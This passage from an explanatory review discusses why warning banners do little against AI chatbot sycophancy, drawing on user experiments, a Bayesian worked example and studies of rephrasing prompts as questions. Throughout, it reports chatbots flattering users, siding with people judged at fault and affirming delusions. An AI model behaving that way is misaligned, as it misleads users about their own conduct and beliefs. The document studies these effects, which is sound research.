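The warning undid much more of the extra trust than of the extra certainty about being right. The estimate for willingness to repair is too imprecise to support a similar claim, because the warning could have undone anywhere from none to about two thirds of that effect.

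Marvel and Ju (2026) tested warning labels in political discussions, and Ibrahim and colleagues report that the labels didn't reduce the overconfidence that sycophancy caused. Orchinik and Rand's warning did reduce attitude change in political chats, where the chatbot argued against most people's views. The subject of the conversation therefore can't fully explain why warnings about sycophancy do so little.

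### Feeling understood

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning affects people's considered judgement of the chatbot, while sycophancy influences people through their feelings. Neither explicit warning significantly reduced people's sense of being understood, validated and cared for. The researchers also cite earlier work in which flattery still affected people who had recognised it as insincere.

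Two other results count against this explanation. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments with imagined conflicts, some replies were warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to apologise. In Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme and certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

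Neither result rules out a role for feelings. A machine-like reply can still validate someone by saying they did nothing wrong, and facts may matter less in a quarrel with a friend than in a debate about gun control. But both results could also be explained by what the chatbot leaves out. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to consider the other person's point of view, and a banner warning people that the chatbot is on their side doesn't supply that point of view.

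### Thinking that the bias affects other people

People often accept that a bias exists but think it affects only others. They can easily dismiss a warning that a chatbot "may" agree with people who are wrong, since most people discussing a conflict don't think they are in the wrong. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants often called the sycophantic chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest".

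This is plausible but untested, because Ibrahim and colleagues didn't ask people how much they thought the chatbot had influenced them compared with other people. A more personal banner might help to test it, such as one reporting that the chatbot had taken the user's side in all six of its replies so far. If people dismiss the general warning because they think it is about someone else, they should find the personal one harder to ignore.

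Cheng and colleagues found that approval had a larger effect on people who saw its source as more objective, which suggests that lowering perceived objectivity should help. But people rated objectivity after reading the reply, and someone convinced by a reply would probably call it objective. Even if perceived objectivity increases the effect, the banners lowered perceived objectivity by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, so any resulting change in how right people felt could easily have been too small to detect.

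Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a warning may give people a false sense that they understand the system, which could make them rely on it more. One of the two studies they cite, by Puppart and Aru, doesn't support this, because its lesson made Estonian students accept fewer of ChatGPT's answers. The fall in trust in Ibrahim and colleagues' own experiment doesn't support it either.

### Nothing to argue against

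Warnings work better against persuasion than against sycophancy. This could be because people who know that a chatbot is meant to change their mind can look for flaws in its arguments, but when a chatbot agrees with them, they would have to question their own reasoning.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment partly tests this explanation, because their chatbot argued for the same policy to both supporters and opponents. Supporters argued back less, as the explanation predicts. But the effect of disclosing the chatbot's intent did not vary significantly with people's initial support. If agreement made a warning useless, the disclosure should have helped supporters much less than opponents.

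This is only weak evidence against the explanation. The experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate difference between supporters and opponents. Its chatbot also gave even supporters new arguments to question, whereas a sycophantic chatbot may give users little beyond their own account of events. The disclosure was blunter too, because it quoted the chatbot's actual instructions. The sycophancy banner was only a warning that the chatbot "may" agree with people who are wrong, although the researchers had told it to take the user's side. None of these experiments tested a disclosure of that instruction.

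### When agreement still counts as evidence

A vague warning can leave even a rational user too confident. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) analyse how a chatbot's agreement raises confidence in someone who updates their beliefs by the rules of probability.

Suppose that someone thinks there is a 60% chance that they were right in an argument, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. They expect the chatbot to agree with 90% of people who are right and 30% of people who are wrong. By Bayes' rule, its agreement multiplies the odds by 90/30:

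1.5 × (90/30) = 4.5, or a probability of 82%

In fact the chatbot agrees with everybody, so its agreement is worthless as evidence and the probability should stay at 60%. Now suppose that a warning convinces the user that the chatbot agrees with 70% of people who are wrong:

1.5 × (90/70) = 1.93, or a probability of 66%

The warning has removed most of the unjustified increase, but the chat lasts for eight turns. If the user treats each agreement as fresh evidence, the odds are multiplied by 90/70 eight times and the probability reaches 92%. This is a mistake, because eight replies from one agreeable chatbot provide little more evidence than one, but it is easy to make when each reply responds to a new detail.

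Better reasoning doesn't entirely solve the problem. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model of an ideal reasoner talking to a sycophantic AI. The user proposes a hunch, the AI affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version, until they are confident of something false. *The AI remembers you but the governance audit doesn't*, a LessWrong post, attributes such a model to Chandra and colleagues at MIT. According to the post, this can happen even if the user knows that the AI might be sycophantic and sees only true information. The result shows that a warning can fail even when the user is neither careless nor vain, but because the user is imaginary, it doesn't show how often real people spiral in this way.

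In the example, the remaining error comes from users not knowing how often the chatbot agrees with people who are wrong. A banner saying that the chatbot takes every user's side would bring the multiplier down to 1 if users believed it, but it wouldn't correct for the facts the chatbot had left out.

### Asking instead of asserting

A user's stance can change what a chatbot writes as well as how the user responds to it. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether the phrasing of a message affects how sycophantic the reply is.

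The researchers compared questions, such as "Was I right to leave early?", with statements, such as "I'm certain I was right to leave early." They also varied how certain the user sounded and whether the message presented the view as the user's own. Models were less sycophantic when answering questions, and more sycophantic when the user sounded more certain or wrote in the first person. Because the researchers controlled the wording, the difference can't come from open-minded users being more likely to ask questions.

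The researchers then had models turn the user's statement into a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the models not to be sycophantic. A direct instruction also helped in a simulation at Georgia Tech that Lee describes, where telling a chatbot not to just agree reduced the number of replies that affirmed delusions by 73.8%.

This suggests that a warning would be more practical if it gave users something to do, such as "Ask whether you were right before saying what you think," rather than only cautioning them that "This chatbot may agree with you when you are wrong." Koyuturk and colleagues' training against sycophancy, which included similar advice, didn't detectably improve people's final answers.

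Asking a question instead of stating a view is unlikely by itself to stop a chatbot from siding with the user. People who post on the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used already ask whether they were in the wrong, and models still sided with half of the posters the forum had judged to be at fault. If the user tells only their own side before asking, the model has nothing else to judge from. Cheng and colleagues also point out that a model can contradict a user and still flatter them. If someone writes that they think they did something wrong, a model that replies "You did what's right for you" contradicts them but excuses what they did. Asking a neutral question may reduce this kind of flattery less than it reduces agreement with factual claims.

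Designers can build the rewriting into the assistant, so that it works for people who have never heard of sycophancy. Dubois and colleagues measured the models' replies, so the effect on users' beliefs is unknown, but it could be larger than a banner's. If rewriting removed a third of the effect that approval had in Cheng and colleagues' live chat, people's sense of being right would fall by about 0.21 standard deviations, more than twice the estimate for either explicit banner. About 360 people per group would be enough to detect that difference.

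Experiments on warnings are also harder to interpret because users' wording affects the chatbot's replies. Someone who has just read a warning may ask more questions or raise more objections, and the chatbot may then answer differently. Part of a warning's effect, or of its failure, could therefore come from changes in the replies rather than in how people judge them. Researchers could check this by comparing the replies that warned and unwarned people received.

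The main obstacle to making chatbots less agreeable is probably commercial. Rathje and colleagues' participants consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones, and Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to a chatbot that had approved of them. Companies would also dislike banners that made people less willing to return. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that an assistant could interview users about a conflict before giving a view, which might feel less like criticism than immediate disagreement does.
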